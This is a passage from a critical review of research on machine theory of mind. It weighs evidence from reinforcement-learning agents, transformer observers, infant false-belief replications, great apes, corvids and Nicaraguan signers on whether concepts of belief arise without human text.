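The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed farther away. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen variation had no significant effect on these measures. So the chaser did use the activity in these directions.

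However, a chaser can succeed by stepping towards the explorer whenever the explorer is in view. For that it needs the explorer's position, which is part of its input. As the two move, the distance between them changes for both, so activity that tracks the distance will be correlated across their networks. Removing that activity would spoil the chase by depriving the chaser of information about where the explorer is, whether or not the chaser represented what the explorer was trying to do.

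The researchers could decode collisions, approaches and escapes from the agents' activity, but these are events and movements, not intentions. They counted a move as an escape if it took the explorer farther from the chaser's last position. The explorer's reward was the same in every episode, so the chaser had little to gain by inferring its goal. A better test would use two explorers that stand on the same square but have different destinations. If the chaser's activity differed between them before either moved again, because of what each had done earlier, that would be closer to a representation of intention.

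The word "shared" refers to activity that two interacting mice have in common, or that two interacting artificial agents have in common. The researchers applied the same analysis to both kinds of pair and found similar features, but they didn't match the activity of a mouse to that of an agent, so the result is not evidence of convergence.

In UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, Weizhe Hong, who co-led the study, goes further and suggests that the team has found a fundamental principle of how any intelligent system processes social information. Mice and small networks on a grid are a narrow basis for that claim. BioTechniques' *When it comes to cooperation, biology and AI share similarities* describes a later study from his laboratory, which trained pairs of mice to coordinate their actions within 0.75 seconds of each other.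 In UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, Hong reports that mice and artificial agents developed similar strategies and neural representations for cooperating. This is evidence about coordination, but an animal may be able to time its actions by watching its partner move, without any concept of belief or intention.

Correlated activity also occurs in systems trained on human text. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for it in interacting language models in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*.

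### What the designers put into these worlds

The agents on the plane, in the kitchen and on the grid received no human text, but people designed everything else. In the kitchen, the researchers generated each partner from two numbers that normally stayed fixed throughout the episode. These numbers are close to ideal natural latents, because any long stretch in which the partner does both jobs reveals both of them, and they explain much of what different stretches have in common.

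The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent trained by reward can pick up a stable hidden variable when doing so increases its reward. It can't show how often the behaviour of agents outside a laboratory depends on such clear and stable variables. The three landmarks have the same limitation, because they gave every agent a choice among three clearly separate goals.

The researchers also chose the labels for their probes, as they do with language models. Some studies go further and train the network on the labels. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), which also uses Overcooked, a network learns to recognise intentions that people listed in advance, such as picking up an onion from the onion pile. The network's success shows that a network can learn these concepts from behaviour when people supply the right answers, but it is little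 evidence of whether the network would have formed them without that help.

### The missing test of false belief

An agent trained by reward gains little from tracking another agent's false beliefs if those beliefs are rare. Suppose an agent competes for food with a rival that always goes where it last saw the food. If the food moves without the rival noticing in 2% of trials, an agent that tracks only the food will predict the rival correctly in the other 98%. Tracking the rival's belief can improve its predictions by at most two percentage points, so training provides little pressure to do it. If the food moves unseen in 30% of trials, the improvement can be up to 30 percentage points.

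*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) was an early step in this direction. In its task, a subordinate agent has to learn whether a dominant one can see the food. The subordinate needs information about what the dominant agent sees now, but not a memory of what the dominant agent saw before something changed.

The word "belief" can also mislead in this field, where it often means an agent's own estimate of something it can't observe. For example, *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) studies estimates of a task's hidden state. Such an estimate would correspond to Sally's own belief about her marble, not to an observer's idea of what Sally believes.

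No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test directly whether agents trained only by reward represent another agent's false belief. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest. In the card game Yōkai, players work together to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one and either reveals or places a hint. Everyone sees which cards a player inspects, but not their colours. The players score more if they end the game early, so it helps to infer what a partner has learned by watching how it moves the cards.

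Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested three training methods that work almost perfectly with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, an older cooperative card game. In Yōkai, agents trained by these methods did worse with partners from separate training runs than with their own, and their representations of belief became weaker. The landmark agents had similar trouble with unfamiliar partners. A concept of belief that applied to any player should work better with new partners than a private convention would. But Yōkai isn't a false-belief test, because players can succeed by working out what their partners know, without predicting what a mistaken partner will do.

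Other researchers have built the concept of belief into their agents. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) uses a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two cooperating agents try to get close to the target while keeping an adversary away from it. The adversary has to infer from their behaviour which landmark is the target, so the cooperating agents gain if it believes the target is the other one.

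The researchers trained each agent to state its own beliefs, using the true answers as labels, and then gave some agents an extra reward for predicting what the others believed. The cooperating agents averaged 1.89 without either change, 2.21 when all the agents stated their own beliefs, and 2.76 when the cooperating agents also received the extra reward. The adversary did better when it received the extra reward instead.

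These results are preliminary and come from one simple game with five training runs per condition. They suggest that predicting beliefs was useful in that game, but that the ordinary reward hadn't led the agents to predict them as well as they could. If other games show the same gap, training by reward could often fail to produce a concept of belief, even if that concept is an efficient way to predict agents.

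## Networks that learn to predict artificial agents

An agent trained by reward benefits from inferring its partner's beliefs only if doing so would change its own next move. Training a network purely to predict penalizes every wrong guess, even when the network could not have acted on a better one. So if representing beliefs and desires is an efficient way to predict agents, these representations should appear most readily in networks trained only to predict.

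### An observer in a grid

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained an observer network to predict agents moving around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured objects. In their false-belief experiment, the agents were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent had to reach a marked square and then collect the object of its preferred colour. It saw only the five-by-five block of squares around it, but it could remember what it had seen. The observer received the whole grid and the agents' moves, but not their rewards, fields of view or identities.

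The observer has three parts. The first takes an agent's past episodes and condenses them into a list of numbers that describes the agent's character. The second takes the current episode so far and describes the agent's present mental state. The third combines both descriptions with the current grid to predict the agent's next move, the object it will eventually collect and the squares it will visit. The researchers train all three parts together, then test the observer on agents that were not used in training.

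To give the agents false beliefs, the researchers made the four objects instantly trade places 10% of the time when an agent stepped on the marked square. An agent near enough to see the swap could adjust its route, but one too far away set off for the old location, as Sally does when she goes to her box.

The test scenes sent an agent past its preferred object and on to the marked square, which was nearer to the object in some scenes than in others. The researchers measured how much a swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back:

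[P(back | no swap) − P(back | swap)] / P(back | no swap)

For the agents, the reduction was large when the old location was within two squares and absent when it was farther away. The observer predicted a similar pattern, although it could see exactly where the preferred object had gone. However, it wrongly predicted that distant swaps would have some effect.

An observer could get much of this right with a crude rule that nearby changes matter more, but that rule doesn't explain the results when the researchers mixed agents with fields of view from three-by-three to nine-by-nine. The observer inferred from past behaviour how far each agent could see, and it predicted that the same swap would affect some agents more than others. It also predicted that an agent misled by a distant swap would correct its course later.

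An observer that had never seen a swap during training made much the same predictions. The objects never moved in its training data, so no agent there could have acted on outdated information about them. But some agents hadn't yet discovered an object and so couldn't head for it. The observer may have learned from this that an agent's behaviour depends on what has come into its view, and then applied that rule to the swaps.

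### What the observer learned and what people supplied

| What the observer had | Where it came from |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's preferred object | learned from behaviour |
| How far the agent can see | learned from behaviour |
| That unseen changes barely affect the agent's next move | learned from behaviour |
| A map of where the agent thinks each object is | trained on the agents' own reports |
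| Separate parts for past episodes and the current one | built in |
| A full view of the grid | built in |

The researchers added the map of beliefs in a later experiment. They first trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, as a probability for each of the 121 squares and for the object being absent. They then trained the observer to predict these reports along with the agents' behaviour. It succeeded, but this is little evidence that it would have formed such a map without the reports. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires access to other agents' beliefs, which observers outside a simulation mostly don't have.

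The names of the built-in parts, "character" and "mental state", shouldn't count as evidence either, because they describe which episodes each part reads, and the researchers chose that division. The observer did use both parts, however. In an experiment with several kinds of agent, its average error in predicting the next move rose from 0.73 to 1.69 when the researchers substituted another agent's character description, and to 1.20 when they substituted another agent's mental-state description. Guessing evenly among the five possible moves would give an error of 1.61.

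The observer sorted the agents that had no memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. Both groups explored the grid by following the walls on one side, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. So an observer can form categories of agents that nobody labelled. The researchers found it hard to see any structure in the observer's character descriptions until they added a penalty that forced the descriptions to be compact.

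The observer was trained on no text and none of the agents was human, so neither imitation of human text nor the predictability of people can explain its success. This is some of the most direct evidence for the world-structure explanation. But the researchers gave each agent in the false-belief tests a single lasting preference, a limited view and a memory, which made the agents resemble those that agency concepts suit best. Like the probes for Noor's belief, the tests also can't distinguish what an agent believes from what it last saw.

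### Two automata in a loop

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, tested whether an ordinary transformer would keep separate track of two agents without any part designed for the purpose. Each agent in their experiments is an automaton, a simple machine with a few hidden states. At every step it receives an input x, produces an action y and moves from hidden state r to hidden state r′, with probability

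P(y, r′ | x, r)

Two of these machines, T and U, form a feedback loop in which each one's action is the other's next input. The input selects the set of probabilities a machine uses at that step. In the main experiment, T has three hidden states and three possible actions, and U has two of each.

An ideal observer would know both machines' rules but see only their actions. It would keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities after every step. Let η be the list of probabilities for T's hidden states, and let M be the table of values P(y, r′ | x, r) for the actions just seen. Bayes' rule then gives the new list

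η′ = Mη / (sum of the entries of Mη)

Ehrlich and colleagues call η a belief state. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict what came next in sequences of eight steps. The network received each pair of actions as one of six symbols, so nothing in the input showed that it came from two machines.

After training, linear probes on the final layer recovered the ideal observer's probabilities for each machine with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 means that a probe accounts for all the variation. Some of this success didn't depend on training. In a version with the machines' roles swapped, probes on the untrained transformer already reached at least 0.83, perhaps because even an untrained network preserves most of the information about only eight symbols. Training raised this to at least 0.998, cutting the unexplained variation from as much as 17% to at most 0.2%.

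The researchers then edited the transformer's activity to replace its belief about one machine with a belief taken from another sequence, leaving its belief about the other machine alone. They compared the transformer's new prediction with the one an ideal observer would make from the same combination of beliefs. On a scale where 0% means no effect and 100% means an exact match, the edits reached about 98%. Partial edits also produced intermediate predictions close to the ideal observer's.

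Whether these edits worked depended on how the researchers found the directions. A linear probe, which predicts beliefs from the network's activity, sometimes picked out directions that correlated with a belief but had little effect on the output. The edits worked once the researchers instead predicted the network's activity from the beliefs. Researchers who steer language models often take their directions from a probe, as Zhu and colleagues did, so some of the weak effects they find may come from the choice of direction.

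Between 13% and 58% of the network's subspace for one belief also overlapped with its subspace for the other, depending on the machines.

Steering failed in loops that included a different two-state machine, the simple nonunifilar source:

| Loop | Belief edited | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three-state machine as T, source as U | three-state machine | 74% |
| Three-state machine as T, source as U | source | 90% |
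| Source as T, three-state machine as U | source | 69% |
| Source as T, three-state machine as U | three-state machine | −41% |

The negative figure means the edit moved the prediction away from its target. When the researchers changed the edit so that it avoided the partner's subspace, the figure rose only to 14%. In every loop without this machine, it exceeded 96%. The amount of overlap doesn't account for the difference, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

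### How many numbers an observer needs

A probability distribution over k possibilities takes k − 1 numbers, because the last probability follows from the others. Suppose T has |R| hidden states, U has |S| hidden states, and U can take |X| different actions. An observer who treats the loop as a single system has to consider every combination of T's state, U's state and U's next action, which U has already chosen but the observer hasn't seen. That takes

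|R||S||X| − 1

numbers. An observer who keeps one distribution for T and another for U needs only

(|R| − 1) + (|S||X| − 1)

If |R| = |S| = 3 and |X| = 2, describing the single system takes 3 · 3 · 2 − 1 = 17 numbers, while describing the separate distributions takes 2 + 5 = 7.

The separate distributions lose no information if the machines' hidden states start out independent. The machines influence each other only through their actions, which the observer sees. Once the observer has taken those actions into account, it would learn nothing more about U's hidden state from knowing T's.

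The saving grows quickly with the number of agents. In one experiment, several three-state machines were arranged in a ring, and each passed its action to the next.

| System | Numbers for a single system | Numbers for separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The main experiment (3 states; 2 states and 2 actions) | 11 | 5 |
| The worked example (3 states; 3 states and 2 actions) | 17 | 7 |
| Telephone with three machines | 728 | 24 |
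| Telephone with five machines | 59,048 | 40 |

These are upper limits, and a network can often use fewer dimensions. For telephone with three to five machines, Ehrlich and colleagues counted how many dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the transformer's final layer. The count differed by at most one from the number needed by an ideal observer with separate distributions. With five machines, an observer tracking the combinations would have needed 124 dimensions.

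### What a "belief" about an automaton is

A belief state in this experiment is the observer's estimate of a machine's hidden state. If Sally were one of these machines, her hidden state might be "heading for the box", and the belief state would include the observer's 80% confidence that she is heading there. The belief state would be about Sally's own belief only if her hidden state recorded where she thinks the marble is. The machines in the experiments have no such states and no goals.

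The result is therefore evidence that a transformer can track two sources of behaviour separately. A transformer would need this ability to attribute different beliefs to two agents, but it could have the ability without attributing any beliefs. The ability isn't specific to agents either. Ehrlich and colleagues present their result as an extension of earlier findings about processes that don't interact.

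### Any process can be two agents

The same paper proves that any process with two streams of observations can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. The proof uses the chain rule of probability. If x and y are the next observations in the two streams, then

P(x, y | past) = P(y | past) · P(x | y, past)

One agent produces y according to the first factor, and the other responds with x according to the second. Each agent can remember as much of the past as it needs. By this construction, the temperature and wind readings from a weather station count as an exchange between two agents.

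So we learn nothing about a process from the fact that it can be described in terms of agents. Such a description can be preferable because it is simpler, but for some processes it isn't simpler. Suppose two thermometers give noisy readings of a room that is always cold, mild or hot. An observer who tracks the room needs two numbers. Someone who treated the thermometers as agents would have to give them enough memory to work out the room's state from earlier readings, which could take far more than two numbers.

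The formulas above compare two agents only with the combination of the same two agents, so the separate description is always shorter when there is something to track about each. They can't tell us when agents are the best description, because one with quite different parts may be shorter still, as in the thermometer example. Ehrlich and colleagues note that a process may have several economical descriptions, and nobody yet knows which one a transformer will tend to learn.

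This simplification can also disappear when the observer sees less. In the loop of T and U, the observer can treat the hidden states separately because the actions are visible. If U's actions are hidden, the observer has to consider every action U might have taken. Each one would have changed both machines, so the observer can no longer estimate their states separately.

To demonstrate this, the researchers built loops of two machines, each with five states and three actions. Describing 95% of the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs took 8 dimensions when the observer saw both machines' actions, and about 22 when it saw only one machine's. The trained transformers' activity followed the same trend. It took an average of 16 dimensions when they saw both machines' actions and 28 or 27 when they saw only one machine's, depending on which was missing. The number rose in all ten comparisons.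 There was no consistent difference at a threshold of 80%, so the extra dimensions account for only a small part of the activity.

This is a problem for the inference from "agents are real" to "any good predictor will represent them". An observer that sees all of the agents' actions may have different reasons to track the agents separately than one that sees only some. The gridworld observer saw everything, and Rabinowitz and colleagues name limited views as a challenge for later work.

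### Beliefs about beliefs

In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on more than a million artificial stories. The network read no ordinary human writing, although people wrote the templates and the questions, which use the word "think". In each story, characters enter a room, and each one puts an object in a container just before leaving for good. During training, the network answered only questions about one character's belief, such as where Oliver thinks the object is. They then asked the network where Oliver thinks Jack thinks the object is.

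If Oliver was still in the room when Jack left, he saw where Jack put the object, so the right answer is Jack's container. If he wasn't, the researchers count Oliver's own container as the right answer. The network chose correctly among three containers on 56 to 79% of these questions, depending on the story's complexity. Wang and Wang compare this with 33% for guessing and conclude that the network had spontaneously generalised to beliefs about beliefs.

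Guessing is too low a standard here. The training questions never required the network to track a belief, because a sentence in the story says where each character put the object before leaving. A network that had learned only to look up that sentence could apply it to either of the two names in the new questions. If the characters and containers were chosen at random, one can work out how often each shortcut would succeed:

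| Characters | Times one character saw another leave | Network | Always name Oliver's container | Always name Jack's container |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 79% | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 7 | 70% | 77% | 57% |
| 5 | 8 | 62% | 73% | 60% |
| 6 | 7 | 66% | 84% | 49% |
| 6 | 8 | 62% | 82% | 51% |
| 6 | 9 | 56% | 80% | 53% |

In five of the six settings, the network did worse than it would have by ignoring Jack. Those five scores all fall between the scores of the two shortcuts, so a network that sometimes looked up Oliver and sometimes Jack could have produced them. Larger networks, with about a billion parameters, scored above 80%, which is still close to the better shortcut's score. To show that a network represents one character's belief about another's, the researchers would need to report its accuracy separately for the stories in which Oliver saw Jack leave.

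### Separate channels for belief and desire

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues built the division into the network. Their simulated pedestrians walk between 24 places in six categories. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of the places it believes are open. All 24 places are open, so every false belief is that some place is closed.

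The network reads a pedestrian's earlier walks and the start of the current one. It first estimates the pedestrian's desires and beliefs, then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path alone. During training, the simulator supplies the correct desires, beliefs and destination. Because the prediction depends on the estimates, a researcher can change one and see how the prediction changes. Replacing the estimated preferences shifted the predicted destinations towards places of the newly preferred type. Marking a place as closed in the estimated beliefs made the network less likely to predict it as the destination, though the effect was complex.

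This network predicted destinations better than networks trained without labels for desire and belief. A comparison network that was trained with the same labels but didn't have to pass its prediction through them did about as well. The labels therefore improved prediction, while the strict division mainly made the network easier to edit.

The network also depends on the assumption that preferences stay fixed, which observation alone couldn't justify. If a pedestrian stops visiting a café, it may have come to believe that the café is closed, or it may have stopped liking coffee. The network can attribute the change to belief because preferences in the simulator never change. Doering and colleagues don't claim that a network could recover beliefs and desires without labels, so their work is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result about rewards and planners.

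### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests both infants and networks with short animations in which simple shapes move around a grid. For example, a shape repeatedly goes to one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and the shape goes either to the same object in its new location or to the other object, which is now in the old location. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and researchers compare their looking times with a network's prediction errors.

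*Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) compared 11-month-old infants on the tests with several neural networks trained on similar animations. The infants expected the shapes to pursue objects rather than locations, and to take efficient routes. The networks didn't capture these expectations. At least for these networks and this amount of training, training on animations of goal-directed agents was not enough to produce a concept of a goal that carried over to new situations.

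Later models did better. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), a model that infers goals and assumes agents act fairly efficiently was nearly perfect on most of the tasks. This is good evidence that concepts of agency predict the shapes' behaviour well, but the model's designers had built those concepts in. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (2024) describes a learned network that improved on earlier results in three of the five tasks and could link a preference to the particular shape that had shown it. The benchmark's tasks concern goals, preferences and actions, so even a perfect score would not show whether a network could predict the behaviour of a shape that was mistaken about where its object was.

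## Animals, infants and people with little mental-state language

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tested 11-month-old infants, who cannot read. Apes and ravens cannot read either. If infants or animals track what others want, know or believe, these concepts can arise without human text. The evidence is strong for goals, weaker for knowledge and disputed for false beliefs.

### Goals

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place and grasped the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the original toy. They seem to have expected the hand to reach for the same toy. When a rod rather than a hand touched the toys, they showed no such expectation. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate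 agents* (Woo, 2023) cites this work as evidence that infants aged 5 to 10 months can infer the goal of a simple reach. Two-step actions are harder for them. When somebody opens a box to get a toy, they tend to treat opening the box as the goal.

Three-month-olds can work out from a person's behaviour which of two goals she has, even though they haven't yet learned to reach for things themselves. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, tested whether infants need their own experience of reaching to understand it. When the infants had seen a person reach for the same object wherever it was, they learned that she was after the object. When they had seen her reach for the same place whatever was there, they learned that she was after the place. They drew neither conclusion from passive movements.

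Great apes also do well in experiments on understanding goals. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person sat feeding a chimpanzee, then stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food some metres away. The chimpanzee usually rushed to that bucket ahead of him. But if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction, the chimpanzee stayed longer where it was, presumably because it thought he was going to fetch the walkie-talkie. He moved the same way in both cases, so a rule based only on his movement would have given the same prediction. A rule that also used the sound might have worked, though it would have to cover a situation the chimpanzee had probably rarely met.

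It's less clear how widely animals apply the concept of a goal. According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*, marmosets attributed goals to another marmoset but not to a moving box. Human infants apply the concept more widely, expecting even animated shapes to pursue objects. If marmosets are typical, many animals may attribute goals only to creatures like themselves, which fits the human-behaviour explanation better than the world-structure one.

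### Who has seen what

Low-ranking chimpanzees prefer to go for food that a dominant chimpanzee can't see or didn't see being hidden. Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) cite this as part of the evidence that apes identify what others perceive, in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*.

The best evidence from birds comes from corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays, which hide food and steal each other's stores. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner let ravens learn to look through a peephole into the next room. Later they played recorded raven sounds from that room while the ravens hid food. The ravens guarded their stores as they did when a rival was watching, but only when the peephole was open. No other bird was in sight, so they couldn't have been responding to a rival's gaze or posture. They seem to have generalised from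 their own experience of looking through the hole.

An older study, by Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton (2001), found that scrub jays moved their food to new hiding places after another jay had watched them hide it, but only if they had stolen food before themselves. Both studies concern what a competitor could see, and neither tests whether a bird expects a competitor to act on a false belief. There are also simpler possible explanations for why jays move their food, including stress. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* cites a review of 20 species of mammals and birds, which concluded that animals are excellent at learning about others' behaviour but poor at understanding their minds.

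The philosopher Jonathan Phillips and colleagues based a general theory on this kind of evidence in "Knowledge before belief". *Knowledge before belief ascription?* (Rakoczy and Proft, 2022) describes their view as follows: the basic form of theory of mind concerns knowledge, and the ability to attribute beliefs that may be false comes second. Rakoczy and Proft agree only in part, because "knowledge" can mean simple contact with a fact or something richer.

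Knowledge is easier to track than false belief, because the observer needs only its own picture of the world and a record of which parts another agent has access to. To attribute a false belief, the observer also has to hold a second picture that it takes to be wrong. The table applies this to Sally's story. In the last column, Anne takes the marble away instead of moving it to the basket.

| What the observer tracks | Sally watched the move | Sally missed it | Sally missed it, and the marble is gone |
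| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only where the marble is | basket | basket | neither |
| Whether Sally knows where it is | basket | no prediction | no prediction |
| The same, and it assumes ignorant people go wrong | basket | box | no prediction |
| What Sally believes, or where she last saw the marble | basket | box | box |

The standard test with two containers therefore can't distinguish a concept of belief from the assumption that people who don't know where something is will look in the wrong place. Removing the marble altogether does distinguish them, but "where she believes it is" and "where she last saw it" still predict the same answer, as in Noor's story.

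### False beliefs in great apes

For years apes failed every false-belief test. Then Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) tried a method that psychologists had developed for infants, which records where a viewer looks just before an agent acts. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched a film in which a man sees someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is indoors, the costumed figure leaves. The man then returns with a stick to search for the figure.

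Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack as the man approached, 20 looked first at the one where he would falsely believe the figure to be. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time. In a second film, about an object hidden in one of two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct box, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Because the figure or object had gone, these tests belong in the last column of the table, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the result. Bugnyar (2017) notes in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* that people had thought nonhuman animals couldn't understand false beliefs.

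The apes might still have learned a behavioural rule, that people search where they last faced an object, without attributing any mental state to them. Kano and colleagues (2019) made this less likely by using a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Up close, some apes found that it was solid, while others found that they could see through it. All of them then watched a film in which a man stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had experienced the solid barrier looked to the object's old location. Both groups saw the same film, so a rule about its visible contents can't explain the difference. The apes must have used their own experience to judge what the man could see. They may then have applied a rule such as "people look for an object where they last saw it", which is already close to a concept of belief.

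Buttelmann and colleagues tested apes by how they helped a person instead of where they looked. Someone moved an object from one box to another, and a man then struggled to open the first box. If he had watched the move, he presumably wanted something else from the first box. If he had missed it, he probably wanted the object, and a helper should open the second box. As a group, the apes distinguished the two cases. This result supports the looking studies, but it doesn't show that apes have a concept of false belief, because an ape that knew only that the man didn't know about the move could respond in the same way.

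The evidence is less clear for monkeys. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* reports that they fail false-belief tasks that infants can pass. But Hayashi and colleagues (2020) found the anticipatory looks in macaques, and the looks disappeared when the researchers silenced part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the same broad region that Zhang and colleagues recorded from in mice.

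### Infants and the failed replications

The ape studies took their method from infant research, where it has since had problems. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 15-month-olds with a version of Sally's story. The infants looked longer when a woman who had not seen the toy being moved reached for its real location, as if they had expected her to reach for the old one. Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked towards the old location before the person acted. Many psychologists concluded that children attribute beliefs years before they pass the spoken test at four. *Psychological reasoning in infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) sets out this view.

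The looking-ahead results proved hard to reproduce. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, did not find the effect in 48 children aged two to three, or in another 78 aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers with the original films, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half of the toddlers looked to the right place even when no false belief was involved, so the result is little evidence about whether toddlers have the concept of belief.

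Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues report in *Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults* that, in one count of 65 published and unpublished studies, failures and partial successes outnumbered full replications. They also cite a suggestion that the tasks that do replicate are those a child can solve by distinguishing knowledge from ignorance. Their project, ManyBabies 2, therefore began with that simpler distinction. Its members include both defenders and critics of the early findings.

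In the project's cartoon, a chaser wants to find another animal that hides in one of two boxes. The chaser reaches the boxes through a forked tunnel with an exit near each one. The researchers measure which exit the viewer watches during the four seconds before the chaser comes out. In one version the chaser saw where the other animal hid, and in the other it was behind a door and saw nothing. Viewers who track what the chaser knows should favour the exit near the right box in the first version, and favour it less or not at all in the second.

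Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report results from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The doctoral thesis of Zimmer, a member of the project, includes the full manuscript. From its statistical models one can work out the share of looking time that went to the right exit, as opposed to the other one:

| Viewers | Last practice film | Chaser knows | Chaser doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
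| Adults | 76% | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 62% | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved as predicted. They even tended to look towards the wrong exit when the chaser was ignorant, perhaps because people tend to expect ignorant agents to make mistakes. Toddlers anticipated the chaser's goal in the practice films, but then looked more at the correct exit when the chaser had no way of knowing where to go than when it knew. This difference was the reverse of the one predicted, and the data favoured a difference between the two versions by about 21 to 1. Zimmer suggests that the timing or difficulty of the films may be responsible, because other kinds of experiment have found that children in their second year track what people know.

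ManyBabies 2 hasn't yet tested false beliefs, but its result casts doubt on earlier studies that used the same measure. A method that can't detect a simple distinction in 521 toddlers is unlikely to have detected a subtle one in a few dozen. The result doesn't directly challenge Onishi and Baillargeon's study, which measured how long infants looked after the event. But McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that a long look may reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that researchers can rarely tell which.

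Some positive evidence comes from a different method. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed toddlers someone who wanted a particular toy and two agents who each opened a box. If the agents hadn't seen the toys move, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the wanted toy used to be, although it was no longer there. They seem to have judged each agent by what it was trying to do, given its false belief. A toddler who registered only the agents' ignorance would have had no reason to favour either. However, the method depends on toddlers preferring helpful characters, and McMillan and colleagues report that a study in 37 laboratories didn't confirm that preference.

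Two-year-olds have also already begun to learn mental-state language. Zimmer's thesis describes a study in which 27-month-olds looked more at a box when a narrator had said that a character "knows" the object is there than when the narrator had said he "thinks" so, although the preference reversed after the narrator asked where the object was. The same verbs that affected the language models' answers about David's wine may therefore help toddlers pass false-belief tests.

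### A new sign language in Nicaragua

Most people learn about other minds while they are learning words for them, so it is hard to know whether the words matter. The two were easier to separate in Nicaragua, where deaf children who had no shared language met at a new special-education centre in Managua in the late 1970s and early 1980s and began to create one. Children who arrived later learned this language, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language, from them and developed it further.

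Pyers and Senghas (2009, *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*) tested eight signers from the first group and ten from the second in 2001, and tested signers again in 2003. In the main task, as described in Scientific American, a series of pictures shows two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. The signer completes the story by choosing a picture of the first boy looking in either the old place or the new one.

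Signers in the first group, who were adults by then, used few signs for mental states and failed the task. Over the next two years, some signers' language developed, and so did their understanding of false beliefs. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language drives a mature theory of mind, over and above social experience. The first group's worse performance supports this, since they had had more years of social life than the second group. The change over time is better evidence than a single comparison. But the samples were small, and nobody assigned signers at random to learn more signs, so greater involvement in the deaf community could have improved both their language and their understanding of false beliefs.

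Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied four deaf adults, aged 26 to 35, who had still less language. They communicated with their hearing families through homesign, gestures they had invented themselves. They had almost no schooling but lived fairly ordinary social lives. The researchers compared them with first-group signers and with hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling.

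The tests used hardly any language. In one, a participant chose the best of three plates of cookies and then discovered that the four cookies on the fullest plate were fake. In another, he found a key in a matchbox. He then had to predict, for money, what a newcomer would choose.

| Test | Homesigners | First-group signers | Unschooled Spanish speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What another person sees | all passed | all passed | all passed |
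| An outdated photograph | all passed | all passed | all passed |
| Fake cookies | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Key in a matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

In the photograph test, the experimenter photographed a toy duck on a chair, put the developing picture face down and replaced the duck with a truck. Every homesigner knew that the picture would show the duck. So they could keep in mind an image of the world that was no longer accurate, but they didn't predict that a person would act on one.

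However, only four homesigners were tested, and half of the hearing adults also failed the cookie test. If homesigners had the same 50% chance of passing it, all four would still fail about 6% of the time. For the matchbox test, which three of eight hearing adults passed, all four would fail 15% of the time. The hearing adults had heard a full language since birth, so language doesn't guarantee success in these games.

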